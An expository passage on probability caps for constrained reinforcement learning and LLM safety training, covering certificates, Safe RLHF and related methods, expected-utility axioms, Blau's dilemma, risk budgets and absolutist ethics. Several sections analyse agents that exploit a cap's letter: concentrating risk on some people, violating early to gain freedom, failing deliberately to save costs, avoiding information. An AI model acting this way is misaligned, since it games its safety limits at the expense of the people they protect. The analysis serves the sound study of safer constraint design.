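Testing each candidate policy separately uses many episodes, and choosing between them afterwards can make the result unreliable. Lu and Yi avoid this with "Bellman distributional certificates", for problems with a finite number of states and actions. They sample the next state many times for each state and action, and work out which transition probabilities are compatible with the samples. They then fill in their table of violation probabilities backwards, using at each step the compatible transition probabilities that make a violation most likely.

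If the true transition probabilities are among the compatible ones, the result is an upper bound on every policy's violation probability at once, so it still holds for a policy that the designer chooses after seeing the data. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound is safely below the cap. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved".

Lu and Yi calculate that the number of samples has to grow in proportion to

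(number of states) · (number of actions) · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

Here ε is the reward the designer is willing to lose and ρ is a safety margin. The algorithm is guaranteed to earn nearly as much reward as the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the cap. Halving ρ quadruples the number of samples needed for safety. There is also a proof that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The upper bound on samples assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a solver can find the best certified deterministic policy, which may be hard.

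For larger problems, they train a randomised policy on whole trajectories and then test it on new ones. They accept the policy if its measured violation probability plus ρ/2 is at most δ. With one cap, ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 trajectories. Under a 5% cap, it can accept a policy with a measured violation probability of up to 0.045. The test that requires 59 clean episodes is far shorter, but it rejects a policy after one violation.

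The certificates were tested on a simulated power grid with a battery. The policy had to keep the probability that the lines' discounted total overload exceeded its limit at or below 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 samples, it found the best deterministic policy in all 60, with a return of 4.464.

For comparison, they also limited the expected cost tightly enough to guarantee the same cap by Markov's inequality. That method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the grid, it could reach a return of at most 4.455, a loss of only about 0.2%. The larger benefit of working with the probability directly was that the algorithm needed far less data.

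## What a capped optimiser is still free to do

Suppose tests on new episodes confirm that a trained policy's violation probability is at most 5%. That probability is an average over everything that varies between episodes, including the starting situation, the policy's random choices and other chance events. An agent that maximises reward under the cap takes risks where they earn the most reward per unit of violation probability, so it can be very unsafe in some episodes if it is safe enough in the others.

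### The policy's own coin

The delivery robot's best policy under the cap is to toss a coin before each trip and take the fast route, through the crowded corridor, on heads. Its average collision risk is then 5%, but the risk is 10% on the fast route and zero on the other.

A designer can prevent this by requiring every policy in a mixture to respect the cap. The robot must then always take the slow route, which lowers its expected reward from 8 to 6. The loss can be proportionally larger. In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, moving right earns the main reward but reduces a second reward that must meet a minimum. If 51% of episodes start in the left state, the best policy moves right with probability 0.96 and earns 0.98. The only deterministic policy that meets the requirement always stays, and it earns 0.49, the lowest reward any policy can earn.

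Szepesvári suggests in the same essay that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers could make random choices reproducible, although accountability would remain a problem.

### Starting situations

If 10% of episodes start in a situation with a 50% risk and the rest have no risk, the violation probability is again 5%. An optimiser can have good reason to produce exactly this pattern. Suppose one parcel in ten is urgent, and the fast route has different risks and rewards for the two kinds of parcel:

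| Parcel | Share of episodes | Extra reward from the fast route | Collision probability on the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Urgent | 10% | 20 | 0.50 |

The fast route adds 20 to the reward per unit of risk with an ordinary parcel and 40 with an urgent one. Under an average cap of 0.05, the robot therefore takes the fast route with every urgent parcel and no ordinary ones. This uses the whole cap, since 0.1 · 0.50 = 0.05, and raises the average reward by 2. If the urgent parcels all go to the same hospital ward, the people along the route to that ward bear all the risk.

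Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this by capping the risk for each starting state separately, although they still average the reward over the starting states. With a cap of 0.05 for each kind of parcel, the robot takes the fast route with every ordinary parcel and with one urgent parcel in ten. The extra reward drops to 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.1 · 20 = 1.1. The average violation probability is still 0.05, but neither kind of parcel now exceeds it. The robot still chooses at random which urgent parcels to take by the fast route, and the risk for each of those is still 50%.

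A cap for every starting state is also harder to satisfy, because no policy is feasible if even one rare starting state lacks a safe enough option. Testing takes longer too, since at 59 clean episodes per starting state, the grid with 25 starting squares would need 1,475 episodes. The cap can also protect only the situations that the state description distinguishes. If the description leaves out whether a parcel is urgent, the robot's urgent and non-urgent episodes count as having the same starting state.

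### Many episodes

A cap on the violation probability of each episode still allows the risk to build up over many episodes. At 0.001 per episode, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 independent episodes is about 0.63. At 5% per episode, a violation is more likely than not within 14 episodes. The risk a cap allows also depends on what the designer counts as an episode. If each trip is an episode, a robot that makes ten independent trips a day with a 5% collision risk on each will have a collision on about 40% of days.

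To limit the risk over a longer period, the designer can treat the whole period as one episode with one violation flag, or divide the period's cap by the number of episodes, which the union bound justifies. A 5% cap over 1,000 trips leaves 0.005% per trip, and confirming that rate at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 trips without a violation.

These figures for repeated trips assume independence. Suppose instead that 1,000 robots share a software fault that has a 0.001 chance each day of making them all collide. Each robot's violation probability is still 0.001, and the expected number of collisions is still 1. But on 999 days in 1,000 there is no collision, and on the remaining day there are 1,000. A cap on the violation probability of each robot's trips allows both this and occasional separate accidents.

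### Averaging over prompts

Each prompt to a language model is a starting situation and each response is an episode, so the number of starting situations is enormous. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is a score learned from people's comparisons of responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It limits the expected cost over all prompts and responses, and adjusts λ during training using a moving average of the costs.

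A response counts as safe if its cost is at most 0, so a very safe response can have a large negative cost. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that safe responses can compensate for unsafe ones when costs are averaged. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies the limit, although the second response is unsafe.

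A 0/1 cost would not allow this, because a safe response would have a cost of 0 and could not offset the cost of an unsafe one. With negative costs, an average limit of 0 does not limit the share of unsafe responses. If 90% of responses have a cost of 1 and 10% have a cost of −9, the average is 0. Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model that already met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer.

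RePO replaces each negative cost with 0 and tries to bring the average of the resulting costs down to 0, which is possible only if every response is safe. It therefore aims for a cap of 0, the case in which a large enough penalty can work. When a response is safe, RePO trains on helpfulness alone, and when it is not, RePO trains on both helpfulness and cost. The penalty weight never decreases, though it has a maximum.

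| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Unsafe according to the cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

All four models are far below the limit of 0 on average cost, but all still give unsafe responses. RePO gives fewer than Safe RLHF and, by the reward model's scores, is also more helpful from both starting points. The two judges were used on different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between the last two columns. Another likely reason is that RePO was trained against the same cost model later used to evaluate it, so the lower figures may be too optimistic.

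### Newer constraints for language models

Later work has not settled on a cost limit for every response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes such a limit as hard to enforce with neural networks, since it applies to every possible response, and limits the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a limit on each response would make training focus on the worst violation, which it calls brittle. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) steers a model's responses without retraining it, and also builds on the average-cost approach. A 5% cap for each prompt would be less strict than a limit on every response, but checking it would take 59 responses without a violation for every prompt.

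Other researchers have kept the limit on average cost and tried to make it more certain that a model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, divide their prompts into two sets. They train on the first with a deliberately strict limit on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then use the second set to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. They prove that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most a level the designer chooses. The proof assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

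With that level set to 10%, none of 30 trials with a small model returned one that broke the limit. This is just enough to support the claim, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce this result only about 4% of the time. In a second experiment, they compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits. Both methods met the three loosest limits and only theirs met the two strictest, but they ran each comparison only once.

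The 10% is the chance that the algorithm returns a bad model, not the chance that a model gives a bad response. A model that passes can still respond harmfully every time to some prompts. The meaning of the cost limit is also uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to both costs doesn't change the comparison, so the data don't determine which responses have a cost of 0.

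Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit a frequency instead of an average. They fine-tune a safety-trained model on a new task, which can undo some of its safety training. Their constraint uses a set of prompts with safe responses, and allows the model's loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of these examples. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to give the safe response.

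A limit on the average rise would not be enough. If the rises are never negative and average at most 0.05, nearly half of them can still exceed 0.1. By Markov's inequality, the share cannot be more than half.

The 0/1 cost jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never below it. With the settings in their main experiments, the ramp is

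max(1 + 10 · (rise − 0.1), 0) = max(10 · rise, 0)

and its average must be at most 0.05. This is a limit of 0.005 on the average rise, with any fall in the loss counted as 0. Markov's inequality then gives the 5% cap. In practice, they therefore train on an average after all, but one in which improvements on some prompts cannot cancel losses on others. The ramp also counts how far an example exceeds the threshold, which the original 5% constraint ignores.

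In the experiments, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 responded harmfully to 35.0% of 700 test prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment classification task, it responded harmfully to 54.6%. Fine-tuning with the constraint instead reduced this to 34.0%, and accuracy on the task was 95.7% rather than 97.3%. The constraint reduced accuracy more on maths problems, from 63.3% to 26.7%, while reducing the share of harmful responses from 63.7% to 36.0%.

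The 5% refers to examples on which the model gets worse, not to harmful responses. The constraint preserved Llama 3.1 8B's already poor behaviour. The model responded harmfully to 78.6% of the test prompts before constrained fine-tuning on the sentiment task and to 77.6% afterwards.

Ji and colleagues give each response a safety budget. Their algorithm, InferenceGuard, generates several possible continuations at a time and uses the remaining budget to choose between them. The aim is to keep every response within its budget. InferenceGuard achieved this with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, but a practical search can fall short, and with Alpaca-7B only 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget. Ji and colleagues also added a fixed penalty for harm to several older methods. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but all of them produced responses that exceeded the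 budget, and they were too cautious with responses that were already safe.

### After the first violation

The 0/1 cost of an episode is 1 after the first violation, and nothing the agent does later can raise it. For the rest of the episode, the best policy maximises reward as if there were no rule. If a delivery robot carries several parcels per episode and bumps into someone while delivering the first, it would take the fast route for the others.

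The agent may also break the rule early to gain this freedom. Suppose an episode offers 100 shortcuts, each of which gives a reward of 1 and always leads to a bump. Under a cap of 0.05, the best policy takes all 100 in 5% of episodes and none in the others. Its violation probability is 0.05, and its expected reward and expected violation count are both 5. If the cap applied to the expected count instead, the agent's expected reward could be at most 0.05.

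A trade-off rate has the same effect if it applies to the 0/1 cost. With λ = 50, taking one shortcut earns 1 and incurs a penalty of 50, so it is not worthwhile. Taking all 100 earns 100 for the same penalty. The robot therefore starts bumping into people at the first opportunity, although it would not start if only 40 shortcuts were left.

A designer can prevent this by also limiting the number of violations, or by ending the episode at the first violation, as Geibel and Wysotzki do. Ending the episode discourages violations if the agent loses future reward. But if the agent is trying to save energy or money, ending the episode also stops it from using any more, so a violation can become attractive.

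### Failing on purpose to save costs

Schmid and colleagues study this incentive in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The usual approach minimises the average cost over all trajectories, safe and unsafe, while requiring a minimum probability of safety. If unsafe trajectories have low costs, the controller lowers the average by failing as often as the constraint allows.

Their smallest example has one decision between two actions. The first has cost 0 and is always unsafe. The second has cost 1 and is safe with probability 0.5. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the usual approach has a unique solution, choosing each action half the time. This gives an average cost of 0.5 and a probability of safety of 0.25. Always choosing the second action would double the probability of safety, but it would also double the average cost, so the controller chooses the unsafe action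 in half of the episodes.

This may be acceptable if a violation is mild and reversible, such as a building getting a few degrees too warm. It makes no sense for an airline, because saving fuel on a flight that crashes has no benefit. Schmid and colleagues therefore minimise only the cost of safe trajectories.

The optimiser chooses which safe trajectories to count towards the score, as long as the counted ones have a total probability of at least the required level. It can therefore leave out a high-cost safe trajectory without making it unsafe. If the score left out only the cost of unsafe trajectories, the controller could improve it by making a high-cost trajectory unsafe. In the small example, a controller that always tries is safe half the time and counts half of its safe trajectories, for a score of 0.25 · 1 = 0.25. The controller that tosses a coin also scores 0.25. A second optimisation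 then selects the safest of the tied policies.

The problem can be solved by turning it into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The state then includes the total cost so far, along with a violation flag if necessary, and one extra decision at the end of the episode determines whether the trajectory counts.

They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle, with a probability of about 60%. The cost was the sum of the speeds that the controller requested. Over 1,000 simulated runs in each of four environments, the average costs were:

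| Environment | Unsafe runs, usual approach | Unsafe runs, safe costs only | Safe runs, usual approach | Safe runs, safe costs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

With the usual approach, unsafe runs had a cost below 1 because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. When it did set out, it took a cautious, high-cost route. In the environment with a slit, requiring a higher probability of safety meant that the robot stayed there in fewer runs, but the cost of the safe runs did not change. With the new objective, the robot attempted the task and took riskier routes, which lowered the cost of its safe runs by between 1% and 24%.

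These results come from dynamic programming on a fine grid. Reinforcement learning found similar behaviour but was usually less efficient. In the environment with a slit, it missed the shortcut, and its safe runs cost 16.30 instead of 14.31.

The delivery robot still tosses a coin under the new objective. If it earns its reward only in episodes without a collision, the fast route is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9 instead of 10. That is still more than 6, so the robot takes the fast route as often as the cap allows.

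### A scratch and a catastrophe

Schmid and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the robot hits an obstacle or does not arrive in time. With the usual approach, most failures were robots that stayed near the start, while failures with the new objective came from risky manoeuvres near obstacles. If a collision does more harm than a missed delivery, the new policy may be more harmful even though both policies succeed about 60% of the time. The 0/1 cost does not measure this difference because it is 1 for either kind of failure.

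A cap on violation probability counts a scratched door and a serious injury equally. A policy that scratches a door in 5% of episodes and a policy that injures someone in 5% of episodes both satisfy a 5% cap. If the second earns slightly more reward, it is the capped optimum. An agent might learn to avoid scratches so that it can use the whole cap for higher-reward actions that injure people.

One solution is to set separate caps by severity, for example 5% for any damage, 0.01% for an injury and 0.00001% for a death. Each cap has its own 0/1 cost and its own flag, and the problem is still a CMDP. The designer does not have to decide how many scratches are as bad as an injury. But a cap does not distinguish between outcomes in the same category, so injuring one person counts the same as injuring ten, and the agent has no reason to prefer a mild injury to a severe one. Testing the cap on deaths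 at 95% confidence would take about 30 million episodes without a death.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, 2026) extend this idea to what is in effect a separate cap at every level of severity, each set by a reference model's behaviour. They want a language model's costs to be "stochastically smaller" than the reference model's, meaning that it should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. They report less harmful responses than with Safe RLHF, including on a separate test set, and similar helpfulness.

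Their training constraint is weaker than this goal. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires the total improvement over the reference model to reach a minimum. Ranks at which the new model is worse do not reduce the total. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 1 in 99% of responses and 10 in the other 1%, while the new model has costs of 0 and 100. The total improvement is 0.99, although the highest cost is now ten times as high. The designer can give more weight to improvements at the highest costs, but deterioration there still doesn't reduce the total.

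Another solution is to limit the expected loss. The designer assigns a number to each harm, perhaps 1 for a scratch, 1,000 for an injury and 1,000,000 for a death, and caps the average total. This cap accounts for severity and for every violation after the first. But the designer has to choose these values, which a cap on probability doesn't require, and the agent can trade one harm for another at those rates. With a limit of 1 per episode, it may scratch something every time, injure someone in one episode in 1,000, or kill someone in one episode in a million. Rare deaths also make the average hard to estimate, because a test of 10,000 episodes would probably include none. Conditional value at risk gives the worst episodes more weight, but it has the same two problems.

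The US rule for rocket launches combines the two kinds of limit. Its individual limit keeps the operator from concentrating the permitted expected casualties on a few people.

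## Whether a cap is a coherent preference

A cap ranks every policy that stays within it above every policy that exceeds it, and ranks the permitted policies by expected reward. We can test whether this ranking is coherent using the conditions of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found these conditions, under which a preference amounts to maximising the average of a single number.

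### The four axioms

The theory compares lotteries. A lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome, and since a policy gives a probability to each trajectory, every policy produces a lottery. Write A ≿ B if A is at least as good as B, A ~ B if they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. In the version that Bowling and colleagues use, the axioms are:

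- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p.

A preference satisfies all four exactly when one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that better lotteries always have a higher expected utility.

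The capped ranking is transitive, and it is complete if the designer adds a rule for comparing policies that break the cap, such as treating them all as equally bad. But it violates independence and continuity.

### Independence

Suppose the delivery robot can also stay at home, which earns 0 and carries no risk. Under a cap of 0.05, the slow route (reward 6, no risk) is better than the fast route (reward 10, violation probability 0.10) because the fast route breaks the cap.

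Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the robot stays at home (tails) or takes its chosen route (heads).

| Route on heads | Expected reward | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 5 | 0.05 |

Both lotteries respect the cap, so the one with the fast route is better. Mixing each route with the same third option has reversed their order, which violates independence.

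Bowling and colleagues illustrate the appeal of independence with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads to one that pays a banana on heads, if both coins pay chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same either way, so it gives no reason to change the preference. Staying at home in half the episodes is also the same either way, but it uses none of the permitted risk and so leaves more for the other half. A supporter of caps can reply that under any limit on an average, what is permitted in some episodes has to depend on what happens in the others.

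### Continuity

For continuity, let A be the coin toss between the two routes, which earns 8 with a violation probability of exactly 0.05. Let B be the slow route, and let C be an episode that earns nothing and is certain to include a collision. A is better than B, and B is better than C. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C has a violation probability of

0.05p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.95p

which is above 0.05 for every p below 1. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of C therefore makes the lottery worse than the slow route. At p = 1 the lottery is simply A, which is better than the slow route. No value of p makes the two equally good.

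A trade-off rate has no such jump. With λ = 30, A scores 6.5, B scores 6 and C scores −30, so the lottery is exactly as good as the slow route at p = 36/36.5 ≈ 0.986.

Strict priority for safety also violates continuity, but it can satisfy independence. As Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, a preference that satisfies every axiom except continuity can still be represented by a list of utilities, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. The two-component rewards of Shakerinava and colleagues have this form. More components cannot represent a cap, because a cap also violates independence.

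### What this means for the reward hypothesis

The four axioms give a utility to each whole history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, so that this utility splits into rewards for single steps. In the simplest case, with no discounting, the axiom concerns two histories, A and B, and one extra step, t. A fair coin flip between "t, then A" and B must be exactly as good as one between "t, then B" and A. The extra step is equally likely in both flips, and only the history that follows it differs.

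The event "at least one violation" fails this test. Let t be a bump, A a history that already contains a bump, and B a history without one. The first coin leads to a violation with probability 0.5, because B contains no bump. The second leads to a violation with probability 1, so someone who wants to minimise the violation probability is not indifferent between them.

Adding a violation flag to the state solves this problem, and so does ending the episode at the first bump, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 after that step. But adding information to the state cannot restore independence or continuity, because those axioms concern the probabilities of whole histories, regardless of what information the histories contain.

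Bowling and colleagues show both failures for CMDPs in general, using a second reward that must average at least 0. Two actions, L and R, produce four histories. LL and RL each earn 1 in the main reward and −1 in the second, while RR earns 0 and 1. An even mixture of RL and RR just meets the requirement and earns 0.5 in the main reward, so it is preferred to LL, which earns 1 but does not meet the requirement. Mixing each option evenly with RR reverses the preference, because both then meet the requirement and the one with LL earns 0.5 rather than 0.25. Their continuity example mistakenly treats RR as unacceptable, although RR meets the requirement, but the example works if LL is the unacceptable history instead.

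### When it pays not to know

An agent that violates independence may be better off without information. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of this for chance constraints, and a smaller example shows how it happens.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 and causes a violation only in a bad state, which has a probability of 0.05. The alternative gives a reward of 0 and never causes a violation. An agent that doesn't know the state can take the action every time. It then gets a reward of 10 each time, with a violation probability of 0.05.

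Now suppose the agent learns the state before it chooses, and applies the 5% cap afresh to each decision. In the good state it takes the action. In the bad state a violation would be certain, so it chooses the safe alternative. Its expected reward is

0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · 0 = 9.5

The information has a value of −0.5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 of reward to avoid it. (If the agent may randomise, it can still take the action in the bad state with probability 0.05, raising its reward to 9.525.) A robot that works this way earns more reward with its camera off if the camera would show which corridors are dangerous today.

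In the second part of Blau's dilemma, perfect information can be worth even less than partial information. Suppose a faulty detector sounds an alarm in 60% of bad states and never in good ones. The alarm sounds with probability 0.03, and the agent then plays safe. If the detector is silent, the chance of the bad state is 0.02/0.97 ≈ 0.021, so the agent takes the action. The agent earns 9.7 on average, so the faulty detector is worth −0.3, and repairing it would lower its value to −0.5.

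Neither result is possible for an agent that maximises a single expected utility, because it can always ignore what it learns. An agent that has no cap but loses 100 per violation makes the same choices as the capped agent. It takes the action when it doesn't know the state and refuses it in the bad state. Its score rises from 10 − 0.05 · 100 = 5 without the information to 9.5 with it. The capped agent's violation probability also falls from 5% to zero, but that reduction doesn't count in its ranking.

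A designer can remove the penalty on knowledge by applying the cap to the whole plan instead of to each decision. Taking the action in both states still earns 10 with a violation probability of 0.05, so the information is worth 0. But in the bad state, the agent then knowingly breaks the rule.

### The dispute over Blau's example

The argument continued in the journal *Management Science* until 1987. Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, replied first, with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They objected that Blau had drawn broad conclusions about rival schools of statistics but only sketched how these followed from the example.

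In 1985 Jagannathan tried another defence by giving the chance-constrained problem a utility function, so that information never has negative value. LaValle replied, in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one and so cannot refute Blau. The agent that loses 100 per violation illustrates LaValle's point, since it chooses as the capped agent does but values information differently. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

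Hogan, Morris and Thompson gave the harshest verdict in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner states the cost of correcting a shortfall after it happens. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people who applied it took the necessary care. They also distinguished mathematical equivalence from economic equivalence. In the example where a policy with violation probability p earns 10√p, a cap of 0.05 and a penalty of 22.4 lead to the same policy, but they lead to different policies as soon as the actions become more or less dangerous.

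Their criticism is convincing when a shortfall has a price, for example when a warehouse can buy extra stock at short notice. It is less convincing when no one can say what a violation costs, which is a common reason for choosing a cap.

### Plans that the agent would later revise

The robot that stays at home on tails runs into the same difficulty. Before the toss, its best plan is to take the fast route on heads, which earns 5 on average. Once the coin lands on heads, the fast route has a violation probability of 0.10. If the robot applies the cap again at that point, it abandons its plan and tosses another coin to choose between the routes. Its average reward drops to 4, and its violation probability to 0.025.

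In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This is Bellman's principle, the basis of dynamic programming. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the only optimal policy for a CMDP may violate this principle.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, go through Haviv's example. The limit is that the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half of all runs lead to a region where it earns nothing and is in a bad state 20% of the time. The other half lead to a state y, where it has a choice. Action a leads to an income of $10 per step. Action b leads to $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states. A plan with b has an average of

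0.5 · 0.20 + 0.5 · 0.10 = 0.15

which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on a. But an agent that started at y would choose b, because 10% is within the limit.

Chong and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing the limit at y. The runs that go to the other region use up 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.10 of the 0.125, which leaves 0.025 for y. Since only half of the runs reach y, the limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Action b exceeds that limit, so the original plan is still optimal.

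They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, because an agent at y knows that it will never enter the other region, yet what would have happened there still restricts it. The adjusted cap can also become far too loose in states that the agent rarely reaches. If an agent with a 5% cap takes no risk in 95% of episodes, its adjusted cap in the remaining 5% is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so it is allowed to break the rule every time. This happens in the example with the bad state when the cap applies to the whole plan.

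Haviv points out that the problem does not arise if the limit applies to each run instead of to the average. For a violation cap, this would rule out violations entirely, because a 0/1 cost of at most 0.05 in every run must always be 0.

### Carrying a risk budget

A more general repair is to make the remaining risk part of the state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) traced the inconsistency to a poor choice of state, and restored consistency by using the probability distribution of the system's state instead. Such a distribution is usually far too large to compute with. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, found that adding one number per constraint to the original state is enough.

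For a violation cap, this number is a risk budget z, the violation probability the agent is allowed from now on. It starts at δ. Before each chance event, the agent chooses a budget for each possible result, and these budgets must average to the current one. At the end, z must be at least 1 if there has been a violation and at least 0 if there has not.

The robot starts with z = 0.05. Before the toss, it assigns a budget of 0 to tails and 0.10 to heads, which average to 0.05. If the coin lands heads, it can therefore take the fast route. It then assigns a budget of 1 to a collision and 0 to a safe delivery, which average to 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.10. It never has a reason to revise the plan. The safety budget in the work of Ji and colleagues is the amount of cost an agent may still incur, whereas z is the amount of probability it may still use.

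A fixed penalty cannot replace the budget because, as Carpentier and colleagues explain, the right penalty depends on the starting state and the level of the constraint. An agent that starts again from a later state with the old penalty will generally miss the required probability.

They illustrate the problem with a dam. The manager sells hydroelectric power over 12 periods at known prices, and the reservoir must hold at least 10 units of water at the end with probability 0.9. It starts with 10 units, can hold 20, and receives a random inflow of 0 to 4 units each period. The most profitable plan tends to miss the target in the driest years, when saving water means giving up the most income. A manager who forgot the plan halfway through a dry year and applied the 0.9 requirement anew from that point would start saving water.

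Whether the budget solves Haviv's problem depends on the definition of "time consistency". Carpentier and colleagues call a plan time consistent if no one has to reconsider it later, and a budget achieves this. Chong and colleagues quote a stricter definition by Shapiro, under which a decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. A budget of 0.10 on heads is available only because the robot would have stayed at home on tails, so it does not meet Shapiro's definition.

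Applying the cap afresh also has a defect, because permitted risks build up within an episode just as they do over many episodes. A robot that takes two shortcuts on one trip, each with a 5% risk of a collision, stays within a 5% cap each time, but its violation probability is 9.75%. With a 5% risk budget, the first shortcut uses up the whole budget, so the robot can't take the second even if it completed the first safely.

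### Probability thresholds in ethics

Moral philosophers have studied this last problem. Absolutist theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) ask what an absolutist should conclude when no one knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but no one knows whether the skier is acting deliberately.

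One answer is to apply the prohibition only if the probability of wrongdoing is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, threaten two different groups. Shooting either one alone is permissible, but shooting both has a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the threshold.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that absolutists have no good way to handle risk. If any risk of wrongdoing is enough to forbid an act, nearly everything is forbidden, since hardly any act is certain to be innocent. If an act is forbidden only when it is certain to be wrong, the prohibition almost never applies. A threshold in between conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if A is right whether or not one does B, and B is right whether or not one does A,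 then doing both is right.

An absolutist could apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts, as a risk budget does. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. Over millions of trials, the courts will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the theory would prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice. If each person instead has a separate budget, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. Jurors who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might now need 99% certainty, while another jury would need only 95%.

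In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi and colleagues (2008) defend the threshold by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. They argue that shooting both skiers is permissible because neither faces more than a 4% risk of being shot while innocent, so neither is entitled to object.

Huemer objects to thresholds of this kind with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. A 10% threshold would forbid the soldier from shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But it would allow the soldier to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each resident faces a risk of only 10%. A collective limit like the one for US rocket launches would forbid destroying the city.

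Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that no theory that judges each act on its own by a fixed threshold can at once give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others, and treat the same acts alike whether they are described singly or together. Such a theory also fails when every option is over the threshold, because it forbids them all even if one is clearly less wrong than the others. A cap likewise gives no guidance when no policy can meet it.

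Lee-Stronach finds two kinds of absolutist theory that escape these results. One gives strict priority to avoiding wrongs. The other lets the value of doing good approach an upper limit that is smaller than the disvalue of the wrong. An agent following the second kind would never do something it was certain was wrong, however much good would result, but it could accept a small risk of doing wrong while still maximising an expected value.

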